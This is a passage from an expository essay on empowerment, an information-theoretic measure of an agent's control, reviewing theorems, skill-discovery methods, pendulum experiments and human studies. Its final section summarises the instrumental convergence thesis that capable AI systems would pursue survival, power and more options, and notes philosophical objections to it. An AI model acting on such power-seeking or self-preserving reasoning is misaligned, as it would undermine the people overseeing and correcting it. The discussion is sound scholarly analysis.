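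The best-known early success of empowerment also depended on such choices. When Klyubin and colleagues had a cart balance a pole, they counted only the angle of the pole after ten pushes, divided into 101 bins. Once the pole had tilted too far to recover, empowerment dropped to zero. But the agent could still push the cart left or right, so if they had also counted the cart's position, empowerment would have stayed above zero. The upright pole might well still have scored highest. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge that the formula gives a definite answer only once someone has fixed the sensors, the actuators, their resolution and the horizon.

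### Unlimited bits in a tiny space

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove that differences too small to matter can produce unlimited empowerment. Z is again the agent's choice of skill, and S⁺ is the state at a random later time. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 determines how far ahead that time tends to be.

Their Proposition G.1 constructs a world with K skills. Each skill takes the agent from the start straight to its own target state, where it stays. With probability 1 − γ, the random time falls before the agent has moved, and the state reveals nothing about the skill. With probability γ it falls afterwards, and the state identifies the skill completely. If all skills are equally likely,

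I(Z; S⁺) = γ log K

and no other set of skills would give more, so this is also the potential empowerment of the starting state. For γ = 0.99 and 1,024 skills, it is 9.9 bits. In a continuous space the agent can have a skill for every point on a line. Cutting the line into n equal segments shows that the later state reveals at least γ log n about the skill. Since n can be as large as we like, empowerment is infinite.

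This proof never mentions how far apart the targets are. Proposition G.2 therefore puts all of them within a distance ε of a single point c. The information is still γ log K. Now take any reward that is smooth in the sense that it changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. The time spent at the start is the same for all skills, so the expected rewards of two skills with targets x and y differ by

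γ |r(x) − r(y)| ≤ γ (d(x, c) + d(c, y)) ≤ 2γε

where d is distance. Adding more skills inside the ball raises the information but not this upper limit.

For example, suppose an agent can choose between 1,024 points within a millimetre of c, and the reward changes by at most 1 per metre. The agent has 9.9 bits of empowerment, but choosing the best point instead of the worst improves its expected reward by less than 0.002. Another agent can choose between only two places, 100 metres apart. It has 0.99 bits of empowerment, but the right choice can improve its expected reward by up to 99. An agent that maximises empowerment would prefer the first agent's situation to the second's.

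Ji and colleagues present this as a limit to their own positive theorem, which links empowerment to usefulness in worlds with a finite number of states. The limit is serious because many goals are smooth. Someone who wants a warm room or a cup within reach cares very little about a tiny difference in the outcome.

Some goals are not smooth, though. A safe opens at one dial position but not at the next, and a surgeon may care about a millimetre. Proposition G.2 doesn't apply to such goals, and fine control can be valuable for them. The proposition also shows only that bad cases exist. In its example, the agent jumps to any target with perfect precision, which no real machine can do. Whether trained agents collect bits from tiny differences is an empirical question, which researchers who teach agents skills had encountered years earlier.

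### From distinguishable skills to distant ones

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method known as DIAYN for learning skills without any task. At the start of each episode, the program picks one of K skills at random, and the agent follows it throughout. A separate network, the discriminator, estimates from each state which skill the agent is using. The agent's reward is

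log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill z in state s, and p is the probability of picking that skill in the first place. Maximising this reward raises the mutual information between skills and states. The results were impressive. A simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips, and an ant-like robot with four legs learned to jump and to walk in curves.

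With equally likely skills, however, the reward cannot exceed log K. Once the discriminator recognises every skill, the agent earns nothing more by making them more different. With eight skills, the ant earns 3 bits per step whether it walks to eight corners of a field or stands still and holds one knee at eight slightly different angles. Eysenbach and colleagues saw the problem and also rewarded the agent for acting as randomly as possible, because skills with random movements need some distance between them to remain recognisable. They avoided a hand-made measure of distance because they wanted a method that works in any environment without further engineering.

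The random movements did not fully solve the problem. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) points out that an agent can fully maximise mutual information by assigning a skill to each position of the ant's joints, and that such small variations are easier to learn than large movements. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) observes that methods that maximise mutual information often learn "static" skills that cover little of the environment.

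*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) traces this to mutual information, which depends on whether outcomes are distinguishable and not on how different they are. It replaces mutual information with a measure based on the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Skills that lead to distant states then score higher than those that lead to neighbouring ones.

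That requires a definition of distance between states. Comparing camera images pixel by pixel would be of little use, so Park and colleagues count the smallest number of steps that the agent needs to get from one state to the other. In practice, the method learns a map φ that assigns a point to each state, under the constraint that a single step can move the agent by at most one unit on the map. Each skill z is a direction, and the reward for moving from state s to s′ is

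(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

so an agent earns by travelling as far as it can in the direction of its skill. Two knee positions that are a few steps apart can't be far apart on the map, while the opposite ends of a field can. The method was the first of its kind to discover varied ways of moving for a simulated four-legged robot and a humanoid from camera images alone.

Distance in steps fixes the problem with tiny differences, but it doesn't measure value. The two ends of a dial can be 1,000 turns apart even if the dial isn't connected to anything, while switching off a fire alarm takes only one step and can matter far more.

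### How to train an agent to seek empowerment

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues use similar skills to train an agent that seeks potential empowerment. One policy carries out the skills, and another positions the agent beforehand. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The positioning policy moves the agent for 100 steps. The state it reaches becomes the starting point for a skill.
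2. The program draws a random skill, and the skill policy carries it out for another 300 steps, or up to 900 in Crafter.
3. A classifier learns to estimate the skill from an earlier and a later state.
4. The skill policy earns more reward the better the classifier can identify the skill.
5. The program estimates how much reward the skill policy can expect from a given state, averaged over eight random skills. The positioning policy receives this average as its own reward.

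The average in the last step is meant as a lower bound on potential empowerment, because a better classifier might extract more information from the same skills, and better skills might provide more.

Ji and colleagues tried the method in three simulated worlds: an arena with an ant and a ball, a table where a robotic gripper can push three cubes, and Crafter. In each, they chose which variables the classifier saw, and thus which changes counted as outcomes. The policies still received all the information.

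| World | Variables that counted | Where the positioning policy went | What the skills did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant and ball | All 42, including joint angles | To the middle of the arena | Spread out in all directions |
| Ant and ball | Position of the ball (2) | To the ball | Kicked and dribbled it in different directions |
| Gripper and cubes | Positions of the cubes (9) | Behind the cubes | Knocked them in different directions |
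| Crafter | Inventory (12) | To materials, which it gathered and used to make tools | Mined, built and made more tools |

The two ant experiments show how much the choice of variables matters. Both used the same robot and arena, but the best position was the middle of the arena when all 42 variables counted and next to the ball when only the ball counted. An agent can score well in the first experiment without ever touching the ball. Two older methods for training empowered agents did much worse. With all 42 variables, they barely moved the ant. When one of them did get the ant to the ball, the ant kicked it into a corner, where there is little left to control.

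In Crafter, the hardest test, the agent receives 1,345 numbers describing its surroundings and chooses among 17 actions. Researchers measure progress by 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie. Without any reward for these, Ji and colleagues' agent reached 7 to 8 of them per episode after a billion steps of training, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that relied only on intrinsic rewards. Their agent gathered materials, made tools and fought or dodged enemies. Early in training it also built shelters out of plants and crafting tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to make things.

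Proponents of empowerment had predicted these behaviours since 2005, but the behaviours had never appeared in so large a world. The choice of variables probably helped a great deal. The twelve inventory features are six materials and six tools, and twelve of the 22 achievements consist of obtaining those items. Several others, such as placing a table or a furnace, use the items up. An agent that seeks control over its inventory is therefore already pursuing most of the achievements. Ji and colleagues tested many variations of the method in Crafter, but they changed how the agent learned and not what counted as an outcome.

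Those variations also show that the estimated empowerment and the number of achievements can diverge. The skill policy's reward normally includes a correction that turns the classifier's raw score into an estimate of information. The correction discourages exploration, so Ji and colleagues phase it in. When they left it out, the agent reached more than nine achievements, the highest number of all, but its scores no longer estimated empowerment. With the full correction from the start, it reached far fewer. Another variation kept many achievements while its estimated empowerment collapsed. So some of the agent's success must come from the exploration that training encourages rather than from seeking empowered states.

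### Why health did not count

Health, hunger and thirst matter in Crafter, but Ji and colleagues left them out of the outcomes because control over health includes the ability to lower it. If health has nine levels above zero, an agent that can reach any of them at will has log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of empowerment from health. An agent that always stays at maximum health and cannot lower it has none from health. An empowerment maximiser would therefore prefer the first agent's condition, although a player would much prefer the second's.

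The agent learned to avoid enemies even though health was not one of the outcomes, because it could still see its health and a dead agent has no control over its inventory. This counts in favour of empowerment, since if someone picks suitable outcomes, the agent can work out by itself what else it needs to protect in order to control them. But it protects its health only as far as that helps it control its inventory. An injury that left it just as able to gather wood would not change the score.

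### High scores from tiny movements

One variation of the method behaved as Proposition G.2 suggests an agent might. Empowerment is defined as the information that a later state provides about the skill, *given the state where the skill began*. For most experiments with simulated robots, Ji and colleagues used a slightly different quantity, training the classifier on pairs of states from anywhere along the agent's path. When they followed the definition strictly and counted all 42 of the ant's variables, the classifier learned to recognise skills from minute changes in the ant's state. The skill policy learned to produce such changes, and the mutual information rose. The positioning policy hardly moved the ant, which ended up far from the middle of the arena.

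The same strict version worked with the ball and the cubes, and it worked best in Crafter. This fits the explanation, because inventory counts are whole numbers and so must differ by at least one piece of wood or one tool, while the ant's joint angles can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

A more flexible classifier caused a similar problem. The ant explored less of the arena than in the standard version, even though its estimated empowerment was higher. Ji and colleagues caution that such estimates are not directly comparable. In the experiment where only the ball counted, the ball visited 280 of the 576 squares during training, compared with 539 in the standard version, and the final skills barely moved it.

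Ji and colleagues prevent this in two ways. First, their standard classifier compares states on a learned map, much as METRA does, and can identify a skill only by the direction the agent has moved on that map. Second, they add random noise to the states before passing them to the classifier, so it can't use differences smaller than the noise. Someone has to set the noise level, and they used more for the ant than for the cubes and none in Crafter. They also tracked practical measures, such as the ant's distance from the middle of the arena or from the ball, because high mutual information did not show that the agent had learned anything meaningful.

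Tiny differences between outcomes are a problem for trained agents, but engineers can manage it by deciding how large a difference must be to count. The definition of empowerment does not set this threshold.

### Do good sensors solve the problem?

Defenders of empowerment can reply that real creatures don't start with arbitrary sensors, because evolution has shaped their senses. Klyubin and colleagues argue that processing information uses energy, so senses that don't help an animal tend to degenerate. Selection also favours sensors that detect dangerous disturbances, so an animal's body can reflect much of what its ancestors encountered. An animal that maximises empowerment with such sensors would only have to fine-tune behaviour that is already directed at the right things. Engineers could similarly give a robot sensors for what matters.

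Klyubin and colleagues evolved sensors in a simulation. An agent lived on a grid with a source at the centre whose signal weakened with distance. The agent's sensor had up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around its body and reported which one received the strongest signal. Klyubin and colleagues selected the layouts with the highest four-step empowerment, minus a small penalty for each detector. Up to 11 cells from the source, the best detectors formed a cluster that registered the agent's position. From 12 cells onwards, they formed an arc that registered only the direction of the source.

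This result doesn't support the defence. The detectors adapted to what the agent could control from its position, and they would have evolved the same way whether the source was food or poison. Selection for empowerment produces sensors that register what an agent can control, as with the animal that keeps its eyes because it can flash a light in the dark. The defence needs sensors that evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce, but then the information about what matters comes from survival, not empowerment.

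That might still be a good division of labour, with evolution determining what an agent senses and empowerment guiding its behaviour from moment to moment, but it has two difficulties. The first is that useful sensors are rarely specialised. Eyes that can tell ripe fruit from unripe fruit, or a leopard from dry grass, can also distinguish a thousand television pictures and sixteen wall colours. The fine resolution that helped the agent's ancestors survive now adds bits of empowerment for every visible detail the agent can control.

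A second, more fundamental difficulty is that a sensor can register that something matters without registering whether it is good or bad. Animals need to feel burns to avoid them, so pain is one of the most useful senses evolution has produced. But the formula for empowerment gives the same value to being able to bring about four distinguishable degrees of pain as to being able to bring about four flavours of fruit. This problem led Ji and colleagues to leave health out in Crafter.

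Ji and colleagues' solution is also not available to an animal under the original definition, where the same sensors inform the agent's behaviour and determine its outcomes. They separated these roles, so the agent could see its health without being rewarded for controlling it. An animal that could not sense its injuries would have no such outcomes to control, but it would also be unable to look after itself. To get the same result, evolution would have to give the animal a second, internal way of selecting which sensations count, which would already serve much of the function of a system of values.

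Designers of machines can choose which variables count. Salge and colleagues suggest calculating an agent's empowerment from a location sensor alone if it is meant to concentrate on moving around. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) takes this further by training skills that control particular variables with as few side effects on the others as possible. In DIAYN, Eysenbach and colleagues improved the ant's performance on a navigation task by giving the discriminator only the ant's centre of mass. They called this "supervision" and said it was unsurprising that more of it improved the results.

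Choosing the variables is a light form of supervision. Ji and colleagues gave their agent a list of twelve variables but never told it that a pickaxe is better than a sapling, or that it needs wood before it can make a table. It learned these things itself. Writing a reward function for the same behaviour would have taken more knowledge of the game and probably several attempts. This is a good reason to use empowerment when an engineer knows roughly which things matter but not which tasks will come up.

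Empowerment's formula stays the same across experiments, but that is a weaker reason to call it universal when someone has to select the variables, such as the ball for one experiment, the cubes for another and the inventory for a third. Each choice reflects a judgement about what is worth controlling, and changing the selected variables changes the agent's behaviour.

A list of variables also cannot express how much each variable matters. Counting only location improves the result for the prisoner, because the wall colours drop out and one outcome remains. But people who care a lot about leaving and a little about the colour would need both on the list, and the sixteen colours would again count for more than the door. The designer could reduce the colours' weight by merging them into two groups, light and dark. Doing this for every variable, until each remaining difference matters about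 equally to someone, would give a sensible measure, but the designer would have to know people's goals before counting outcomes.

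## When more control does mean more usefulness

The best evidence for empowerment is that agents that seek control have repeatedly solved tasks nobody gave them, such as balancing poles, riding simulated bicycles and fetching keys. People seem to like control too, even in games that offer no reward. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues show mathematically that if every outcome is equally likely to matter, more control ensures a higher minimum expected reward.

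### Why an upright pendulum offers more control

Jung and colleagues simulated a pendulum with a motor at its pivot. The pendulum starts hanging down, and the motor is too weak to lift it in one go, so the pendulum has to swing back and forth to build up energy. At every step, the agent worked out where each of five possible pushes would take the pendulum, calculated the three-step empowerment of each resulting state, and chose the push that led to the highest value. Although it had no instruction to aim for the top, the agent swung the pendulum up and balanced it there, moving it almost exactly as a controller optimised to do this as fast as possible did.

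The explanation is that a small push has a much larger effect at the top. There, gravity pulls the pendulum further in whatever direction it is already moving, while at the bottom gravity pulls it back. Suppose the pendulum is one metre long and has no friction, and a brief push gives it a small velocity v. After t = 0.6 seconds, the push has changed the angle by

upright: (v/ω) sinh(ωt) ≈ 1.02 v

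hanging: (v/ω) sin(ωt) ≈ 0.30 v

where ω is the square root of gravity divided by length, about 3.13 per second. The same push moves the upright pendulum 3.4 times as far. If a sensor reads the angle with a small amount of bell-shaped noise, this adds log₂ 3.4, or about 1.75 bits.

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, derive the general rule. For small pushes, empowerment in nats is

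E = max ½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ)

where ρᵢ measures how strongly the later state responds to a push in direction i, and σᵢ is the share of a limited total effort that the agent spends on that direction. Empowerment is therefore highest where the system amplifies pushes most. Tiomkin and colleagues connect it to Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly two nearly identical starting positions drift apart.

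In some systems, falling also ends all control. Jung and colleagues' second test used a simulated bicycle that counts as fallen once it leans more than 12 degrees. After that, no action makes any difference, so empowerment is zero. The agent kept the bicycle upright from a wide range of starting positions. In many of the cases where it failed, no controller could have prevented the fall.

An agent that looks only a fraction of a second ahead can still get a pendulum upright, even though Salge and colleagues observed that the pendulum sometimes has to pass through states with less empowerment than its current one. It gets through these because the agent picks the best state it can reach next, even if every option is worse than the current state. Jung and colleagues suspect it also helps that empowerment in these systems rises gradually towards the upright position, so an agent can follow small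 local differences. They expect less success with isolated "gateways", such as a place where a taxi can pick up a passenger, because these affect empowerment only when they are within the agent's horizon.

The most difficult test was the acrobot, a two-link robot that resembles a gymnast on a high bar and has a motor only at the hips. The agent swung it up into a handstand and held it there. But pushing with full force in one direction or the other is not enough to balance an acrobot, so Jung and colleagues added a third action, taken from a standard controller for the handstand position. This action is useful only very close to the handstand, and the agent had to get there by itself. Still, Jung and colleagues had already decided that a handstand was worth its own action. They also set the horizon and noise level for each system by trial and error.

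Seeking empowerment can also speed up learning. In another experiment, the agent had to learn how the pendulum moves while controlling it. It settled into its final behaviour after 3 episodes, while RMAX, a standard method that explores to maximise a given reward, took between 23 and 165. RMAX did better in the end, scoring 78 against 56 on the objective it was optimising. The comparison of speeds somewhat favours the empowered agent, because its model generalised from a few observations, while RMAX had to explore a grid cell by cell and find out where the reward was. Still, it is impressive that the empowered agent reached nearly optimal behaviour in three episodes without any reward.

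### Two objectives that coincide

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, attribute these successes to a "coincidence" between two objectives, meaning that both lead to the same state. In the systems they discuss, an agent that moves towards higher empowerment ends up at an unstable equilibrium, such as an upright pole, and engineers often want to stabilise the system there. The paper calls this tendency to reach unstable equilibria the "essential property" of empowerment and uses it to check its estimates. An estimate that does not lead the agent to the upright position is probably wrong.

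Checking whether an empowerment estimate leads to the upright position is a sensible test for an algorithm. But researchers who accept an estimate for that reason can't then use the upright position as independent evidence that empowerment finds useful states.

The two objectives can also easily conflict. Jung and colleagues concede that an agent that maximises empowerment would fail if the task were to hold the pendulum at a slant. They reply that this would be an unnatural task, and that balancing is the most natural one if nobody has specified anything else. That answers the slanted pendulum, but not the case of a ceiling lamp on a rigid rod. Keeping the lamp hanging still is as natural a task as balancing, yet an empowerment maximiser with a motor would turn the lamp upside down.

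### What attracts people to control

Experiments with people could show that control is valuable in a wider range of situations, but they have to test separately whether people seek control and whether people benefit from it.

The largest study used *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to make new ones, such as lava from fire and earth. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything, and players receive no reward apart from the new elements. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players. They defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can help to make in one further step, rather than as a channel capacity. For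 example, "human" can help to make 83 other elements, while "alien" can help to make only one.

Players favoured empowering elements in three ways:

- They were more likely to use a new element immediately if it led to many others. The regression coefficient was 0.47, compared with 0.04 for simulated random play.
- They were more likely to go on playing after making empowering elements (0.41). Recent successes as such had the opposite effect (−0.31), perhaps because people like to stop on a high note.
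- They preferred combinations that promised an empowering result (0.38) to others they could have tried. A preference for elements they had rarely used was weaker (0.22).

For the third result, Brändle and colleagues had to estimate what players expected, since players don't know the recipes. They trained neural networks to predict, from the meanings of words, which combinations would work and what each would produce.

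Empowerment is hard to separate from success in this game, because a combination that produces nothing gives the player no empowerment. Brändle and colleagues therefore compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures. The coefficient for empowerment in this comparison was 0.08. The analysis used the game's actual recipes, so the figure is not strictly comparable to 0.38, but it suggests that much of the players' apparent preference for empowerment was a preference for making something new. Players may also have had other goals, such as making a solar cell.

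A follow-up experiment tested whether people need to understand the elements. In a similar game, 97 participants saw the normal names and pictures, and 98 saw nonsense names and scrambled pictures. The recipes were the same in both versions. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 in the first version and −0.05 in the second. People can only seek control if they can foresee it, and in this game they did so using what they knew about fire, water and human beings.

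These results concern motive. To test whether seeking empowerment improves performance, Brändle and colleagues had computer programs play the game 1,000 times, with 200 attempts per game. A program that chose combinations by empowerment collected more elements than human players, while one that preferred rarely used elements did barely better than chance. However, the empowerment program knew all the recipes. Seeking empowerment is also almost bound to help in this game, because the aim is to make new elements and empowerment counts how many new elements a player can make next.

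*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, by Eunice Yiu and colleagues, separates control from variety. In the first of two studies, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines that turned a star into another star. One machine produced the same size whichever slot the star went into, another produced a large, medium or small star depending on the slot, and the third produced the three sizes at random. Only the second machine gives its user any empowerment, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The other two give none, even though the study describes the single-size machine as "purely controllable".

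Participants mostly understood which machine they needed. Asked to make an extra small star, 46 per cent of the children and 81 per cent of the adults chose the correct slot, where the study puts chance at a third. The last question was which machine they would like to keep:

| Purpose | Children who chose the empowering machine | Adults who chose the empowering machine |
|---|---|---|
| To work and make new things | 49% | 75% |
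| To play with | 31% | 59% |

Adults preferred the empowering machine for both work and play. Children choosing a machine for play spread their choices about evenly over the three. This fits poorly with the view that people seek control for its own sake, since nobody sets a goal in play and empowerment should therefore influence choices most there. The preference was stronger when people had work to do and could expect to need the control.

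In the second study, 66 children and 60 adults saw two machines. The slot determined the star's size on one machine and its brightness on the other, and the remaining property was random. Both machines offer 1.58 bits of control, so they have equal empowerment. But most participants chose the machine that controlled the property relevant to their task. When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73 per cent of the children and 80 per cent of the adults chose the one that controlled size. For brighter things, 71 per cent of the children and 88 per cent of the adults chose the one that controlled brightness.

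Older experiments with infants, reviewed by Yiu and colleagues, give better evidence that control itself is attractive. Three-month-old babies with a ribbon running from one foot to a mobile learned to kick to make it move. In a similar experiment, babies smiled and cooed when their actions reliably caused an effect, but not when the effect happened by itself. Moving a mobile is of no obvious use to a baby, but it may be useful practice. Yiu and colleagues point out that a child who discovers that a stick moves whatever it touches can later use one to fetch a toy. Such benefits might have led us to evolve a liking for control, but they don't show that each new bit of control is worth having.

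### Language-model agents that get things done

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) compared the effective empowerment of language model agents with their success at tasks. Effective empowerment is how much an agent's current action reveals about a random later state. In text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, adding obstacles or disks lowered empowerment relative to its theoretical maximum, and average reward fell with it. They also report a strong correlation between empowerment and average performance in two more realistic tests, WebArena, where agents use websites, and τ-bench, where they use software tools.

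The estimate of empowerment does not use the goals, so it could help to evaluate agents when nobody can score their work. But the agents were told to reach goals, which in the two games were random squares or arrangements of disks. An agent that is bad at such tasks tends to repeat itself or try impossible moves, which have little influence, while a good one reaches many different states because its goals vary. The correlation shows that competent agents have influence when they pursue varied goals, and it would be much weaker for an agent that used its influence on things nobody had asked for.

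### A guaranteed minimum

Ji and colleagues' theorem gives more precise conditions under which control must be useful. Its setting resembles one of their experiments, in which an agent starts at the bottom of a hallway with locked areas on either side and a key at the top. An agent that maximised potential empowerment fetched the key and then went to the middle of the grid, from where it could quickly reach many places. This is a simple case of the corkscrew argument, since the agent had no plans for any of the locked areas.

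The theorem (Theorem 4.3) applies to worlds with a finite number of states. The agent has a set of skills, and as before Z is the choice of skill and S⁺ is the state at a random later time. Then someone draws a reward for each state, independently and from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of zero. The agent learns these rewards and picks the skill with the highest expected reward. If J is the average of this best expected reward over all possible draws, then

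J ≥ I(Z; S⁺) / (c√(2π)) ≈ 0.5 × I(Z; S⁺)

where the mutual information is in nats and c is about 0.80. Since this holds for any set of skills, it also holds for the skills that attain the state's potential empowerment.

The simplest form of the theorem assumes that the variance of each reward equals the number of states, so the result doesn't depend on how finely the world is divided into states. If we split every state into two that the agent reaches equally often, the average of their two independent rewards varies less than a single reward would, and doubling the variance offsets this. If each reward has a variance of 1 instead, the guarantee must be divided by the square root of the number of states.

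The proof has two steps. The first compares a particular skill with a skill picked at random. An agent that knows the rewards can always do at least as well as the better of these two. If their expected rewards are x and y, the better one is

max(x, y) = ½(x + y) + ½|x − y|

Rewards average to zero over all draws, so the ½(x + y) term averages to zero, leaving half the average size of the gap. The gap is normally distributed, so its average size is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Let D be the root mean square of this standard deviation over the skills. Then J is at least D/√(2π).

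The second step shows that D cannot be small if the mutual information is large. D depends on how much each skill's outcome probabilities differ from the average over all skills. When the differences are small, the later state carries little information about which skill the agent used. Ji and colleagues use the inequality ln(1 + x) ≤ c√x to prove that I(Z; S⁺) ≤ cD. Combining the two steps gives the theorem.

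If an agent can reach either of two outcomes with certainty, and we ignore the time it spends at the start, then D is 1. The first step guarantees a reward of 0.40 and the complete theorem guarantees 0.34, while the true value is 0.80. With 100 such outcomes, the guarantee is 2.3 and the true value is about 25. Ji and colleagues likewise found that the guarantee becomes looser as the number of skills grows and tighter as the skills become more reliable.

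The theorem does support the claim that empowerment helps with unknown goals, but it assumes that everything in the world is relevant. Like Myers and colleagues' bound, it therefore doesn't apply to a person who cares about the rooms but not the toggles. It also assumes that the agent learns the rewards before it acts and finds the best skill without any effort.

### Why a minimum is not a ranking

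A higher guaranteed minimum doesn't imply a higher actual value. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with two states. With slightly different numbers, their example also works when the rewards are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1).

In state A, the agent can choose between two outcomes and always gets the one it chooses. Its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the rewards are X and Y, the agent takes the larger one. The sum averages to zero, and the difference X − Y has a variance of 2, so its average size is √2 × √(2/π) = 2/√π. The expected best reward is half of that:

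1/√π ≈ 0.564

In state B, the agent can aim for any of three outcomes. It hits the one it aims for with probability 0.8 and gets each of the other two with probability 0.1. Because the three outcomes are symmetrical, choosing them equally often maximises the mutual information. The outcome then has an entropy of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, and the uncertainty that remains once the agent's aim is known is

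−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.922 bits

so empowerment is 1.585 − 0.922 = 0.663 bits.

For the expected reward, suppose the agent aims for the outcome with reward X when the other rewards are Y and W. It can expect

0.8X + 0.1Y + 0.1W = 0.7X + 0.1(X + Y + W)

The sum in brackets averages to zero and is the same wherever the agent aims, so the expected best reward is 0.7 times the average of the largest of the three rewards. For any three numbers, the largest minus the smallest is half the sum of the three pairwise gaps. Each gap averages 2/√π, so the largest and smallest rewards are 3/√π apart on average. By symmetry, their averages are equally far from zero, so the largest averages 3/(2√π) ≈ 0.846. The expected best reward is therefore 0.7 × 0.846 ≈ 0.592.

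| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Two, always hit | Three, each hit 80% of the time |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.663 bits |
| Minimum guaranteed by the theorem | 0.243 | 0.132 |
| Expected best reward | 0.564 | 0.592 |

An agent that maximises empowerment chooses A, even though B would prepare it better for an unknown reward. Both rewards are well above their guaranteed minimums, so the theorem holds, but A has the higher minimum.

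The reversal occurs at any hit rate in state B from 78 to 89 per cent. At 89 per cent, B's expected best reward is 0.707, a quarter more than A's, but B still has slightly less than one bit of empowerment. Ji and colleagues' example uses a hit rate of 23 in 30, just below this range. It still gives a reversal because they also let rewards vary more when there are more outcomes. With equal variances, B's expected best reward would be 0.550, and A would be the better choice.

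### When some outcomes matter more than others

So far every outcome has been as likely to matter as any other. Ji and colleagues also consider uneven reward priors, which let rewards vary more in some respects than in others. Their Proposition H.1 shows that the guarantee then shrinks to

J ≥ √λ × I(Z; S⁺) / (c√(2π))

where λ is the smallest variance of the rewards in any direction, and equals 1 for the even prior. A direction here is any pattern in which rewards can vary across the states, such as one state getting better while another gets worse. If one such pattern has a variance of only 0.01, the guarantee falls to a tenth. If some pattern never occurs at all, the guarantee is zero.

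A guarantee of zero doesn't show that control is useless, but Proposition H.2 describes cases where it is. Suppose an agent can travel to any of 1,024 towns that are always equally good, all rich in some years and all poor in others. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent has 9.9 bits of empowerment, but its choice of town never makes a difference, so J is exactly zero. Adding more towns raises empowerment without limit and leaves J at zero. Ji and colleagues hold the total variance of the rewards fixed, so the stakes can be as high as one likes. The result, which they summarise informally as Theorem 4.5, doesn't require the outcomes to be close together, unlike the collapse they found in continuous spaces.

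Small differences between the towns add little to the value of choosing among them. If each town's reward also has an independent part with a standard deviation of 0.001, being able to choose among all 1,024 adds only about 0.003 to the expected reward. A choice between two towns whose rewards vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 adds 0.564, though it has only a tenth of the empowerment.

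An uneven prior also makes the choice between states A and B much worse. If only the three outcomes of state B ever carry a reward, an agent that maximises empowerment still goes to A and gets nothing, when it could have had an expected reward of 0.592 in B.

### When control is a fair guide

In one setting, empowerment ranks states perfectly. Suppose that all outcomes are certain once the agent has chosen, and that their rewards are independent draws from the same distribution. An agent that can reach N outcomes gets the best of N draws, which is higher on average the more draws there are. Empowerment is log₂ N, so it puts the states in the same order. For standard normal rewards, the values are:

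| Outcomes | Empowerment | Expected best reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.56 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 1.03 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 1.42 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 1.77 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 3.25 |

Ten bits of control are worth more than one, but less than six times as much. Someone who has to give up something for control, such as time or safety, should therefore not treat every bit as equally valuable.

Outside this ideal setting, control is a fair guide to usefulness if the outcomes are about equally likely to matter and have similar stakes. These conditions are more plausible when an agent compares two positions that offer the same kind of control, such as the corner and the centre of a board, than when one offers doors and the other toggles. The positions should also be about equally reliable, or the order can reverse, as it does for A and B.

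The agent also has to learn its goal while it still has its options, and the horizon should roughly match the time it will then have to act. On the five-by-five board, a horizon of eight steps rates the corner and the centre equally. That is correct for an agent with eight steps to reach its target but misleading for one with two.

Survival tasks are an easier test for empowerment. A bicycle that has fallen over can't go anywhere, so almost any goal that involves riding it requires keeping it upright. For balancing, empowerment only has to distinguish having options from having none, which it can do even if it would rank the remaining options badly. An agent that has learned to stay on the bicycle still has to decide where to ride, and that decision depends on which destinations are worth reaching.

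## Whether keeping options open serves almost any goal

Defenders of empowerment often argue that options help with almost any goal, including goals the agent has yet to learn. They generalise from cases like that of a cyclist, who has a reason to stay upright even with no destination in mind. If the claim were true without restriction, the counterexamples would be much weaker, because toggles and television channels would be useful for most goals simply by being options. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI use a version of the same argument to predict what machines with unknown goals would do, and they have done much of the formal work on it.

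### From what helps to what agents do

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro conjectured that AI systems with very different goals would all try to gain power, since power would help them reach those goals. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps to achieve something else. Bostrom argued that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many different intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His list contains survival, keeping one's current goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later authors added power, which some of them define as having more options. Applied to options, the argument has four steps:

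1. An agent with more options can do better at most goals.
2. More options are therefore valuable to most agents.
3. Agents tend to pursue what is valuable to them.
4. Most capable agents will therefore try to gain options and keep them.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, and Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, both object to the third step. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and might fail. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic problem with Bostrom's reasoning, which needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The paper argues that neither of two leading accounts can support the alarming conclusions.

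The first step has a different problem, which is that "more options" can mean two things.

### Adding options and having more of them

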